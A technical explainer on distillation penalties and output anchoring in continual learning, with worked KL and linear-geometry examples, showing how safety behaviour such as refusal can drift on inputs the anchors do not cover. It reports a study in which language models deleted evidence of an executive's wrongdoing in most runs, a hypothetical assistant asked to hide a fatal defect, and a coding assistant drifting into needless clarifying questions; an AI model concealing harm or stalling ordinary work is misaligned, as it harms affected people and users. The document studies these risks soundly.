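# Distillation Penalties and the Inputs They Do Not Cover

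## What a distillation penalty does and where it is computed

A distillation penalty is a term added to a machine-learning model's training loss to discourage the model from changing its answers. The developer keeps a frozen copy of an earlier version, called the reference model. During further training, the outputs of the two versions are compared on a chosen set of inputs, and the more they differ, the larger the penalty. Developers use it when they want to train a model further without losing its existing abilities or, in language models, the behaviour learned in earlier safety training.

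### Why models forget

The models in this report are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number measuring how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Often the data do not all arrive at once. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as incremental learning from a stream of data whose make-up changes over time, where "incremental" means that new learning should add to the old and not overwrite it.

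When a neural network trains on something new, it tends to lose earlier abilities quickly and drastically, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve old and new tasks, and training on the new task changes them to reduce the new loss, regardless of the effect on the old task. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 found that even a little training on new data caused severe forgetting. Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors had guessed in 1986 that the damage would be mild, because the effects of many small weight changes on old tasks might mostly cancel out. The same network can learn both tasks if the examples are interleaved, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

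Interleaving therefore works, but it requires the old data, which the developer may have discarded or have no right to keep. It is also expensive. According to van de Ven and colleagues, companies often retrain the whole network from scratch periodically.

A model can forget trained habits as well as knowledge. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by Kevin Lu of the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an attempt to build an internal company assistant from Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. Training on company documents raised the model's score on questions about the company from 18% to 43%, but its score on a standard test of following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. This kind of unintended change is called drift.

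### From compression to anchoring

Distillation began as a way of making models smaller. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one, which are probabilities for every possible answer. Shown a picture of a BMW, a good network assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" but a far smaller one to "carrot", and the difference reflects which things look alike. A small network that matches all these probabilities therefore learns more from each image than it would from the label "BMW" alone.

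Two features of that method carry over to continual learning. The small network is trained to match the large one on a particular collection of inputs, which Hinton and colleagues called the transfer set. These inputs don't need correct answers, because the large network supplies the targets.

In continual learning, the teacher is an earlier version of the model and the student is the version being trained. The transfer set becomes the anchor set, and its members are the anchor inputs (van de Ven and colleagues call them "anchor points"). Output anchoring means holding a model near its earlier version in this way, without constraining its weights or internal activations.

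Thinking Machines used a similar method to repair its assistant. The developers first mixed 30% general chat data into the document training, which kept the instruction-following score at 79%. Then, in a separate phase, they distilled from the original Qwen3-8B on chat prompts unrelated to the company. This raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company-knowledge score from 36% to 41%. A distillation penalty also trains the model to stay close to the original, but does so during the new training instead of afterwards.

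### The loss, part by part

With a distillation penalty, the quantity that training reduces is

L = L_new + λ · (average over anchor inputs x of KL(reference output at x, current output at x))

**L_new** is the ordinary loss on the new material. For a language model trained on sample answers, it is small when the model gives high probability to each successive word of those answers.

**The reference output and the current output** are two probability distributions for the same input. The reference model is frozen, so its output for that input does not change. A language model produces a distribution over the next token (which may be a word or part of one) at every position in the text, so the penalty compares the two distributions at each position.

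**KL** stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same possible answers z,

KL(P, Q) = sum over z of P(z) · ln(P(z) / Q(z))

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no. The reference model gives them 90% and 10%, and the current model gives them 80% and 20%. Then

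KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2)
= 0.9 · 0.1178 + 0.1 · (−0.6931)
= 0.1060 − 0.0693
≈ 0.037 nats

That penalty is small because the model's answers changed only slightly. If the current model had swapped the two probabilities, to 10% and 90%, the divergence would be about 1.76 nats, roughly 48 times as large.

The divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. With the current output first, the same 90/10 and 80/20 pair gives about 0.044 nats. The difference between the two orders grows when the current model starts giving an answer that the reference model almost never gave. If the reference model gives an answer 0.1% of the time and the current model gives it 10% of the time, the divergence is about 0.10 nats with the reference first and 0.37 with the current model first. Both orders are in use, and Thinking Machines put the current model first. Some papers use cross-entropy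 instead of KL divergence. The two differ only by a quantity that depends on the frozen reference model, so they push the weights in the same direction.

Hinton and colleagues also raised the "temperature" of the outputs before comparing them, which flattens the distributions so that unlikely answers count for more. At a temperature of 2, a 90/10 split becomes 75/25.

**λ** (lambda) sets how much weight training gives to staying close to the original model relative to learning the new task. At zero, there is no penalty. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, varied λ while training two small language models on mathematics and programming, and tracked measures such as refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and power-seeking. The measures moved by an average of 4.68 percentage points with no penalty, and by 4.26, 3.80 and 2.29 points with weights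 of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. Improvements shrank along with deteriorations, as one would expect, because the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

At each training step, the program computes L_new on a batch of new examples. It then runs both versions of the model on a batch of anchor inputs, computes the average divergence, multiplies it by λ and adds the result to L_new. Finally, it adjusts the current model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total. At the first step the two versions are identical, so the penalty is zero and does not affect the update. It takes effect only once training on the new examples has changed the current model's outputs on the anchor inputs.

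The main alternative penalizes the weights themselves for moving away from their old values, usually more strongly for weights that seem to have mattered for earlier tasks. Output anchoring allows any weight to move any distance as long as the outputs on the anchor inputs stay the same. It also does not require estimating each weight's importance, which van de Ven and colleagues consider very hard to do correctly.

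### Where the anchor inputs come from

Ideally the anchor inputs would be the old data, or would at least span the same range of inputs. Their coverage is how well they represent the situations in which behaviour is meant to stay the same. If the old data are unavailable, the developer needs surrogate data.

The easiest surrogate to obtain is the new task's inputs, which the developer already has. In the method called Learning without Forgetting, the developer runs the reference model on these inputs, records its outputs and penalises the model being trained for departing from them. Van de Ven and colleagues report that this tends to work well when old and new inputs have similar structure, such as when all are natural photographs, but that in general the new inputs are not guaranteed to be suitable.

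Developers can also collect inputs elsewhere, and nobody has to label them because the reference model supplies the targets. Zhuo, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prior-Free Continual Learning with Unlabeled Data in the Wild* that developers can gather large amounts of such data from outside the old tasks and discard it after training. They also found that some collections made results worse, so adding data does not always improve coverage.

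The developer can also keep a small store of old inputs or train a second model to generate imitations of them. Stored inputs are real data, but there may be few of them, and privacy rules may forbid keeping any. Generated inputs don't require storing old data, but their quality depends on the generator, and good generators are difficult to train when the data are complex. Random patterns can be enough for simple problems, and Anthony Robins got reasonable results with them in 1995. For harder problems, the inputs used to compute the penalty need to resemble the old ones, and van de Ven and colleagues describe how best to choose them as largely an open question.

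### Two tests of what survives

Most of the evidence on these choices comes from image classifiers, and the results depend heavily on how the experimenter tests for forgetting. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), by van de Ven and Andreas Tolias, separated test conditions that earlier papers had tended to conflate, two of which matter here.

A network might first learn to tell pianos from guitars, and later learn to tell saxophones from violins. A task-incremental test gives the network a picture and indicates which of the two tasks it belongs to. If the picture belongs to the first task, the network only has to choose between piano and guitar. In a class-incremental test, the network receives only the picture and must choose among all four instruments.

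The class-incremental test is much harder than the task-incremental test because the network has to tell apart classes it never saw together in training, such as guitars and violins. In the task-incremental test, the network is told which lesson each picture comes from, so a developer could avoid forgetting completely by keeping a separate network for each lesson. A method can therefore look successful on the task-incremental test and fail on the class-incremental test with the same pictures.

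A deployed assistant is closer to the class-incremental case. When an email raises a question of public safety, no one labels it as such, so the model has to recognise this and then respond properly.

### The office assistant

Suppose a company that makes household heaters uses a language model as an office assistant. The model drafts letters, summarises meetings and tidies spreadsheets, and its developer regularly updates it on that work. To prevent drift, the developer adds a distillation penalty against the original, carefully tested version. The anchor inputs are thousands of everyday office prompts. One day a manager tells the assistant that a heater defect has killed a customer, and asks it to reword the test reports so that the regulator will not notice. The original version would have refused, but the penalty does not directly measure whether the updated version would too, because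 it is computed only on the everyday office prompts.

Regular updating of this kind already happens. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, retrains its coding assistant on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours, after running it through test suites. The paper also gives an example of drift. The reward did not penalise the assistant for code it had not written, so the assistant came to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The developers noticed in their monitoring that editing rates were starting to fall, and corrected the reward. They could see the trend because users request edits constantly. A request to hide a fatal defect might arrive once in several years, or never, which is too rarely for monitoring to show a trend.

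Even a competent assistant cannot be relied on to refuse. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) placed 16 language models in a simulated company where the chief executive had harmed an employee who had found evidence of fraud, and then asked the model to delete that employee's messages. Each model's instructions were to obey the executive and protect profits. Over ten runs per model, the models deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so every time, while its later GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. Rivasseau did not test a distillation penalty, but the gap between those two models shows how much it matters whether an update preserves refusal.

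The worry can be described as one about the assistant's values. "Value" here means a stable tendency to act in certain ways across situations, and implies nothing about inner experience. An assistant has a value in this sense if it declines to conceal danger whether the product is a heater, a medicine or a bridge, and whoever is asking, but not if it balks only at a particular wording. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) took a similar approach to Anthropic's Claude models, inferring values from patterns in their responses and making no claim about the models' intrinsic properties. It identified 3,307 values in about 308,000 conversations, and three quarters of them appeared less than 0.04% of the time. The labels were very fine-grained ("filial piety" was one), so a rare label need not mean a rare tendency. Still, models evidently have few occasions to show many of these values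 in everyday use.

Ordinary prompts can also fail to distinguish one set of values from another. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, trained some models on principles for an autonomous, virtuous agent and others on principles for an agent subordinate to human authority. Either kind of agent has reason to refuse a request for help stealing a grandfather's wallet, and the researchers worried that such prompts might not reveal what was distinctive about each set of principles. The two groups differed clearly on matters of the model's own power and independence. The subordinate models also behaved less safely on ordinary harmful requests, so everyday prompts did distinguish the groups to some extent.

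The manager's request to the heater company's assistant is not in the anchor set, so the loss contains no term for it. Even a few such requests would have little effect on an average over thousands. Whether the assistant keeps refusing therefore depends largely on how refusal is built into the model. If the assistant refuses using the same internal mechanisms that it uses to write honest meeting summaries, anchoring the summaries may also preserve the refusal, a side effect that can be called spillover. If the mechanisms are separate, the assistant can stop refusing while still answering every office prompt as before.

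## What the penalty leaves free to change

A linear model is the easiest place to see which changes a distillation penalty leaves free. Such a model turns each input x into a list of numbers φ(x), its features, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

When training changes the weights by Δw, the output on x changes by Δw · φ(x). Suppose the penalty allows no change on the anchor inputs. Then Δw · φ(a) must be zero for every anchor a, so Δw is at right angles to every anchor's feature vector. It is therefore also at right angles to every vector in the anchors' span, the set of vectors made by scaling and adding those feature vectors. The penalty is zero for any such weight change, however large.

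For an input x outside the anchor set, φ(x) is the sum of a part inside the span of the anchor features and a part at right angles to it. When a weight change incurs no penalty, only the second part affects how much the output on x changes. If that part is zero, the output on x stays the same, even though x was never an anchor. Otherwise, weight changes that incur no penalty can move the output on x by any amount.

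The number of anchors matters less than the number of different directions they cover. Ten thousand near-identical office prompts may fix the model's behavior in only a few directions. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from a proof for linear models and for logistic regression, which turns a linear model's output into a probability. The proof shows that a learner can recover the whole training signal from its old data by comparing old and new predictions on a small set of vectors, one for each independent direction in the old features, however many examples there were. Building the ideal set requires all the old data at once, so Jung and colleagues approximate it. On a version of the ImageNet picture collection split into successive tasks, with a memory equivalent to 0.3% of the data, their method reached 60% accuracy, compared with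 30% for replaying stored examples.

### An example with three weights

Suppose a model has three features and two anchors, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The new task has one input, (0, 0.6, 0.8), whose output must rise by 1. Another input, (0.6, 0, 0.8), is not an anchor, but its output should stay the same. For the heater company, the anchors would be everyday office prompts, the new task's input would be a new kind of office work, and the unanchored input would be the manager's request to hide the defect.

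Many weight changes would raise the new output by 1. Ordinary gradient training of a linear model, starting from the old weights, converges to the smallest one. Without anchors, that change is (0, 0.6, 0.8), which raises the new output by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and the uncovered output by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

With strict anchors, the first two weights cannot change. The third must produce the whole rise, so it increases by 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the uncovered output moves by 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0. Anchoring increases the drift from 0.64 to 1.0 because, without anchors, the second weight produces part of the rise and the third changes less.

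| Anchors (strict penalty) | Weight change | Change on new input | Change on uncovered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.64 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1.25) | 1 | 1.0 |
| the same two and (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The effect grows as the new task becomes more like the anchors. If the new input were (0, 0.96, 0.28), the third weight would have to rise by about 3.57. The uncovered output would then move by 2.86, compared with 0.22 without anchors.

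Anchoring can also reduce how much the output changes at an uncovered input. For example, the input (0, 0.8, 0.6) shares most of its features with the second anchor. With the original new task, its output moves by 0.96 without anchors and by 0.75 with them.

The last row of the table adds a third anchor, (0.8, 0, 0.6). The three anchors now span all three dimensions, so no nonzero weight change is at right angles to all of them. The uncovered input is still not an anchor, but it is now protected because it equals 4/3 of the third anchor minus 7/15 of the first. However, adding the third anchor also makes the new task unlearnable.

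*The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) describes the general version of this failure. Its idealised learner solves each new task using only weight settings that are still optimal for every earlier task. In linear regression, this means updating the weights only in directions orthogonal to the old data. The learner never forgets if some weight setting solves all the tasks, but otherwise it can get stuck on solutions to the first task and fail to learn the second.

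### What a finite λ trades off

In practice λ is finite. Let the loss be the squared error on the new task plus λ times the average squared change on the anchors. With the two original anchors, the weight change (0, 0, 1.25) brings both terms to zero, so training ends there for any λ above zero if it runs long enough. If λ is small, training first moves close to (0, 0.6, 0.8), which solves the new task, and then moves slowly towards (0, 0, 1.25) to reduce the penalty. During this second phase, the drift on the uncovered input grows from 0.64 to 1.0 while performance on the new task hardly changes.

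With three anchors the two terms conflict, and λ sets the compromise:

| λ | Change on new input (target 1) | Change on uncovered input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

In this example, the drift is about 0.69 times the amount learned whatever the value of λ, slightly more than the 0.64 without anchors. The anchors and the new task determine the direction of the weight change, and λ determines only its size. Raising λ therefore reduces drift only by making the model learn less, and a developer who wants less drift for the same amount of learning would have to change the anchors.

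### The same geometry inside language models

Language models contain many linear layers, each of which multiplies an incoming vector, called a key, by a matrix of weights. Researchers who edit single facts in a trained model change these matrices directly, so the three-weight example applies almost literally. *AlphaEdit* (2024) uses a strict constraint. It collects keys from sample text representing the knowledge to be preserved, then removes the part of every weight change that would alter what the layer produces from those keys. Unlike output anchoring, this holds internal vectors in place, but the free directions arise in the same way.

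Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, used AlphaEdit to write 2,000 false facts into Llama-3-8B, an open language model. About 99% of the edits took hold, but the model's score on neighbouring facts, which should not have changed, fell from 89% to 69%. The method remained stable up to 3,000 edits and began to degrade after around 5,000. Large-scale editing also damaged general abilities and refusal behaviour. Suresh and Hariharan note that the method computes its free directions once, from a fixed sample, so the guarantee covers only that sample. Their experiments don't show how much of the loss in refusal behaviour came from gaps in the sample and how much from the number of edits.

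*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the constraint affected the results. In Llama-3-8B, the sampled keys were concentrated in only a few dozen directions, and *AlphaEdit* treated all the others as free. Switching the constraint off barely changed the results. Most of the protection came from a separate term that kept every weight change small. Strengthening the constraint preserved neighbouring facts better but made many more edits fail, because the blocked directions also carried information that the edits needed. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same weakness, in which an edit loses strength when its key overlaps heavily with the protected keys. The third anchor in the example caused an extreme form of this problem.

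In real models, few directions are completely unused. *BetaEdit* (2026) traces a slow leak in preserved knowledge to "free" directions that are only approximately free. The leak grew with the number of edits and was often larger than in an older method without the constraint.

### Small updates to a neural network

The output of a whole neural network is not a linear function of its weights, but for a small enough weight change it is nearly so. Yang and colleagues use the standard formula for the average KL divergence on a set of reference inputs, which is the distillation penalty before multiplication by λ. If Δθ is the change in the network's weights, then

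average divergence ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The formula has no term in Δθ alone, because the divergence is at its minimum when training starts.

F is the average Fisher information on the anchors, a matrix with one row and one column for each weight. It assigns a penalty to every direction in which the weights might move. This penalty depends on how fast the log probability of each possible answer changes on each anchor input as the weights move in that direction. It is the average of the squares of these rates, with each answer weighted by the probability that the reference model gives it. A direction has zero penalty if a small move along it leaves every anchor's output distribution unchanged to first order. Such directions correspond to the third weight in the two-anchor example.

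The penalty also depends on how certain the reference model is. For a question with two answers, where the model gives one of them probability p, the penalty for a given small shift in the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 50% and about 0.001 at p = 99.9%, so the same shift incurs a penalty about 250 times smaller on an anchor where the model is almost certain. Routine prompts with obvious answers therefore constrain the weights only weakly.

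Large networks seem to have many free or nearly free directions. *Local vs Global continual learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) analyses forgetting with a similar formula, in which the curvature of the old tasks' loss replaces F. The paper cites earlier measurements showing that a trained network's loss is almost flat in most directions. In theory, a deep network made only of linear layers has roughly as many curved directions as the square root of its number of weights, or about a thousand for a million weights. In the paper's own experiments, the number of curved directions rose less than proportionally as the network learned more tasks.

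Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained small classifiers on both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained a copy further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped, leaving the digit labels correct. They calculated how much of the weight change behind the swap could be reconstructed, to first order, from the outputs on digits alone. The share was about zero for convolutional networks, a common design for images, and 0.11 for a small fully connected network. A penalty on digit outputs would have registered little or none of the change that mattered for clothing in those networks. The share was 0.73 in a simulated quantum network, so it depends heavily on the architecture.

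### Where the approximation fails

The example from the previous section, in which the reference model answers "yes" 90% of the time, shows roughly how small a change must be for the quadratic formula (applied to the log-odds) to be accurate. If the updated model answers "yes" 89% of the time, the formula gives 0.00051 nats, and the true divergence is 0.00052. At 80%, the formula gives 0.030, and the true divergence is 0.037. At 10%, it gives 0.87, about half of the true 1.76.

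The other difficulty is that F changes as the weights move. A direction that was free at the start of training may later affect the anchors, and a costly one may become free. The distillation penalty itself remains correct, because the program recomputes it at every step. It is the forecast made from F at the start that goes wrong. Zhang and Chen met a version of this problem. When they trained a fresh copy of the small fully connected network to match only the altered model's digit outputs, it picked up about 41% of the trouser–sandal swap, much more than the first-order figure of 0.11 would suggest. (Such transfers, called subliminal learning, are the subject of a theorem discussed later.)

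Methods that rely on a stored description of the old tasks are more vulnerable to large weight changes. Lanzillotta and colleagues raised the learning rate so that the weights moved further between tasks. One method they tested, orthogonal gradient descent, records which weight directions affected the old outputs and keeps later updates at right angles to them. On a set of small photographs split into five tasks, its forgetting rose from 27 percentage points at the lowest learning rate to 38 at the highest. With replay, which recomputes the loss on stored examples, forgetting fell from 10 points to 6 over the same range.

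### From the anchors' average to other inputs

A different kind of guarantee avoids weights altogether and compares how often inputs occur. Let D(x) be the divergence between the reference model and the updated model on input x. Let P be the distribution from which the developer draws the anchors, and Q the distribution of inputs that the model meets in use, with probabilities p(x) and q(x). Then

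average of D under Q
= sum over x of q(x) · D(x)
= sum over x of p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · D(x)
≤ (largest value of q(x)/p(x)) × (average of D under P)

The last step works because D(x) is never negative. Suppose 90% of the anchors are letters and 10% are spreadsheets, and after an office reorganisation the two become equally common. If the mix within each kind stays the same, the largest ratio is 50/10 = 5, for spreadsheets. An average divergence of 0.01 nats under the anchor distribution then means an average of at most 0.05 nats in the new conditions.

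Suppose that Q includes requests to mislead a regulator and P includes none. For those requests p(x) is zero, so the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no limit. The updated model could match the reference model perfectly on every letter and spreadsheet but differ from it completely on these requests. If such requests are present in P but rare, the bound is finite but weak, as the arithmetic in a later section shows.

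Even for letters, the developer measures the divergence on a finite sample that probably won't include tomorrow's letter, so some further argument has to connect the sample to the distribution. Peng and colleagues prove such a guarantee for training losses, assuming that the examples are independent and that the losses do not change too abruptly with the weights. The guarantee is useful only with many more than n log n examples, where n is the number of weights. For a model with eight billion weights, n log n is about 180 billion. This limits what anyone can prove from the sample, but it does not imply that the model will fail on the next letter, because trained networks usually do much better on new inputs than such worst-case guarantees suggest.

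The bound is also only a ceiling. Outside the anchors' support it leaves open the possibility that the outputs stay exactly as they were.

### What never forgetting would require

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, ask what an algorithm would need to avoid the gaps that anchors can leave. In their framework, a criterion marks each weight setting as acceptable or unacceptable on each task. After every task, an optimal learner must have a weight setting that is acceptable on all the tasks so far, for every sequence of tasks drawn from some permitted class. Tasks with the same acceptable settings must also have the same effect on the learner.

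The theorem on memory concerns what the learner must store. Two weight settings are equivalent if they are acceptable on exactly the same tasks. A learner has perfect memory if it can use what it has stored to reconstruct at least one setting from every group of equivalent settings that the tasks so far have not ruled out. It needs this because only one of the remaining groups might be acceptable on a future task. If the learner cannot reconstruct a setting from that group, it cannot find one that is acceptable on every task.

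The proof assumes that the candidates the learner can reconstruct include no setting already ruled out, that the learner never brings back a candidate it has dropped, and that for every group of equivalent settings, some finite series of tasks would rule out all other settings. The last assumption is the most demanding because it requires a very rich class of possible tasks.

A learner can have perfect memory without storing every example. In the three-weight model, a learner that has fixed its outputs on the first two anchors needs to retain only the first two weights and the fact that the third is free. Two anchors and their target outputs are enough to record this.

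According to the theorem on computation, optimal continual learning is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Knoblauch and colleagues assume that the sets of acceptable weights can be any polytope (a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions) or certain more complicated surfaces. They rely on earlier results about how hard it is to decide whether such sets overlap.

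Their illustration doesn't establish hardness for a linear learner that still has its old data. It is a linear model that must predict each old example to within a fixed error, so each example puts two linear inequalities on the weights. A learner that has kept all the inequalities can search for a common solution in polynomial time by linear programming. Peng and colleagues accept that the problem is hard in general but avoid the difficulty by assuming from the start that some weight setting solves every task.

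Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) provide independent support for the need for memory. In *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, they prove that in the worst case a learner that goes through its tasks once needs memory proportional to the number of tasks, even when a single rule fits them all. If the learner can go through the tasks repeatedly, it needs close to the memory required for one task, and the number of passes grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks.

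Knoblauch and colleagues think their result explains why methods that store or imitate old data had outperformed methods that add a penalty. In their view, a penalty amounts to a strong assumption about where the solutions to old and new tasks overlap, and the assumption is usually wrong. Zhuo and colleagues gave this analysis as their reason for adding outside data to the anchor set. Both theorems concern guarantees against every sequence in a rich class, so neither implies that a distillation penalty will fail on an ordinary series of updates. They also do not cover behaviour that no earlier task required. The assistant's refusal to hide a fatal defect could count as forgotten in this framework only if refusing were part of one of the tasks.

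### Freedom and pressure

These results all describe which changes the penalty fails to prevent. The model drifts only if the new training also pushes it in a direction the penalty leaves free. In the three-weight example, the third weight was free and the new input had a value of 0.8 for the corresponding feature, so learning the new task pushed that weight up.

If the same model has a fourth feature that neither the anchors nor the new input use, the penalty leaves the fourth weight completely free. But gradient training changes a linear model's weights only by adding multiples of its training inputs' feature vectors, and the fourth feature is zero in all of them. The fourth weight therefore never changes, and an input at (0, 0, 0, 1) keeps its old output even though the penalty does not cover it.

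Zhang and Chen's experiment included a similar comparison. Alongside the copy trained on swapped labels, they trained another on the same pictures with the correct clothing labels. Both copies had the same architecture and starting weights, so a penalty on digits would have left them equally free to confuse trousers with sandals. Only training on the swapped labels produced that confusion.

The training method itself can move a free weight slightly, even when fitting the new data does not require it. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, including those that no example affects. The popular optimiser Adam rescales each weight's step separately, which can turn an update away from the directions that the examples alone would give.

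The order of tasks also affects how much a model forgets. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) measures forgetting as the average loss on tasks already seen and takes the worst case over all permitted collections of tasks. For certain orderings, even this worst case shrinks towards zero as training continues.

The pressure from a new task has a direction as well as a size. If the new task had required the output to fall by 1, the uncovered output would have fallen too. For the heater company, an office update might make the assistant more willing to hide the defect, make it less willing, or have no effect. Much depends on whether the update rewards something that the manager's request also involves. Training the assistant to make every edit exactly as instructed could well do so, because the manager is asking for an edit.

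## Anchoring on the new task's own inputs

The new task's inputs are the easiest anchors to obtain, and they also have a theoretical advantage. In the linear model of the previous section, gradient training moves the weights only along the feature vectors of these inputs, so a penalty on them covers every direction in which the weights can move. Suppose the old and new tasks share a network's single linear layer, which is followed by a separate output layer for each task, and the old output layer stays fixed. If training leaves the old outputs exactly unchanged on the new inputs, they stay unchanged on every other input too.

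This guarantee does not carry over to real networks, because they are not linear. Since 2016, researchers have been measuring how much of the protection remains, mostly in image classifiers.

### Learning without Forgetting

In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) started from AlexNet, an image classifier trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They wanted to add a new classification task without using any ImageNet images. They treated the network's last layer as specific to each task and all the earlier layers as shared.

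"Learning without Forgetting" first runs the original network on every new-task image and records the probabilities it gives to the old categories. The network produces these probabilities even when no old category fits the image. For example, a handwritten 7 is not an ImageNet object, but the network still gives a specific probability to each of the thousand ImageNet categories.

Next they added a randomly initialized output layer for the new classes and trained only that layer until it stopped improving. Without this warm-up, errors from the untrained layer would disturb the shared layers as soon as training began.

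Finally, Li and Hoiem trained the whole network on the sum of the ordinary classification loss on the new labels and a distillation penalty. The penalty compared the old output layer's current probabilities with the recorded ones, at a temperature of 2 and usually with a weight λ of 1. Both losses use the same images, so each image passes through the shared layers only once. This made the method faster than joint training, which interleaves old and new data and which they treated as the upper limit on their method's performance.

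The network scored about 57% on ImageNet before learning anything new. Its ImageNet accuracy afterwards depended on the new task:

| New task | Learning without Forgetting | Plain fine-tuning | Joint training with old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC (everyday objects) | 56.2 | 55.3 | 56.9 |
| Bird species | 54.7 | 50.9 | 55.3 |
| Indoor scenes | 55.9 | 53.9 | 56.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 49.8 | 47.0 | 57.0 |

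With photographs as anchors, the method came within 0.7 points of joint training and prevented between half and two thirds of the loss that plain fine-tuning caused. With digits, which had nothing to do with the old task, it fell 7.2 points short of joint training but still beat plain fine-tuning by 2.8 points, preventing a little over a quarter of the loss.

Joint training on digits and ImageNet barely reduced performance, so the network had room for both tasks, but the digit anchors failed to steer training towards weights that served both. According to Li and Hoiem, a dissimilar new task makes the shared weights drift considerably, and the penalty cannot fully correct this because the two sets of images have very different distributions. They write that the digits provided "poor indirect supervision for the old task".

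Sometimes the tasks themselves conflict. When Li and Hoiem taught bird species to a network trained on Places365, a scene dataset, its accuracy on scenes fell by 8.4 points with fine-tuning, 3.8 with their method and 1.5 with joint training. If no method can do better than joint training, better anchors could have avoided at most about 2.3 of the 3.8 points lost with their method.

After VGG, a larger network than AlexNet, learned the bird species, its ImageNet accuracy was 60.6% with Learning without Forgetting and 68.6% with joint training. That gap of 8 points compares with 0.6 points for AlexNet. Li and Hoiem suggest that joint training may benefit more from a network's extra capacity. That would fit the geometry described in the previous section, since a larger network has more ways to fit the same anchors. However, they tested only two networks.

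They also tried penalising changes to the weights and lowering the learning rate of the shared layers, but both did worse than output anchoring. Other reasonable measures of the difference between outputs did almost as well as the distillation loss.

Li and Hoiem left open the theoretical question of whether anyone could bound performance on the old task when training preserves the outputs only on a sample from a different distribution. They also suggested keeping a set of unlabelled images to represent the old tasks, an option that Zhuo and colleagues later compared with new-task anchors.

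### A disagreement about the old data

Furlanello, Zhao and colleagues independently developed almost the same method in *Active Long Term Memory Networks* (2016). They concluded, however, that a network needs its old inputs to fully retain an old ability. Their network first learned to recognise toy vehicles on a turntable and to tell which of 88 camera positions each picture was taken from. A copy then learned the 1,000 ImageNet categories, while the frozen original supplied targets for the old tasks.

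| Training on ImageNet | Camera-position accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3% | 46% |
| Penalty on ImageNet images | 57% | 40% |
| Penalty on the old turntable images | 90% | 41% |

Before this training, the network identified the camera position 91% of the time. Replaying the old images therefore preserved the ability almost completely, while anchoring on ImageNet images preserved only about two thirds of it.

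Furlanello and colleagues argue that new images are enough only if they vary in the same ways as the old ones. The turntable pictures showed each toy from every angle under controlled conditions, whereas an object in ordinary photographs typically appears from a single viewpoint. If the new inputs don't vary in the same ways as the old ones, the developer has to store old inputs or generate substitutes.

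Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks. They started with a large, varied dataset and added small ones, while Furlanello and colleagues did the reverse. Fine-tuning therefore did much less damage in Li and Hoiem's experiments, so the penalty had less to prevent. They also attribute part of the difference to the warm-up. Fine-tuning on birds left ImageNet accuracy at 50.9% with the warm-up and 42.5% without it, while their own method changed by only about a point.

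The results support this account. The penalty on ImageNet images prevented about 61% of the loss in camera-position accuracy, almost the same share as the 62% that Li and Hoiem's method prevented for birds. Accuracies on such different tasks are not strictly comparable, but the two papers' results seem to differ less in how well new-task anchors work than in how much accuracy would have been lost without them.

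The heater company's assistant resembles Li and Hoiem's case in one respect, because a language model learns from a large and varied collection of text before any narrow update. But its refusal to hide a fatal defect may be closer to the camera positions, because everyday office prompts may never vary in whether they ask the assistant to conceal a danger.

### Why the distance between tasks matters

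In *Encoder Based Lifelong Learning* (2017), Rannen Triki, Aljundi and colleagues examined the weakness of anchoring on the new task's inputs by comparing Learning without Forgetting with joint training. They found that Learning without Forgetting makes two substitutions. It replaces the old labels with the old network's outputs, which is reasonable if that network was accurate. It also replaces the old images with new ones, which is safe only if the two sets have similar distributions.

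A standard inequality makes the second condition precise. Let the measure of drift be the share of inputs on which the network's top answer has changed. Then

share changed on old inputs ≤ share changed on new inputs + TV

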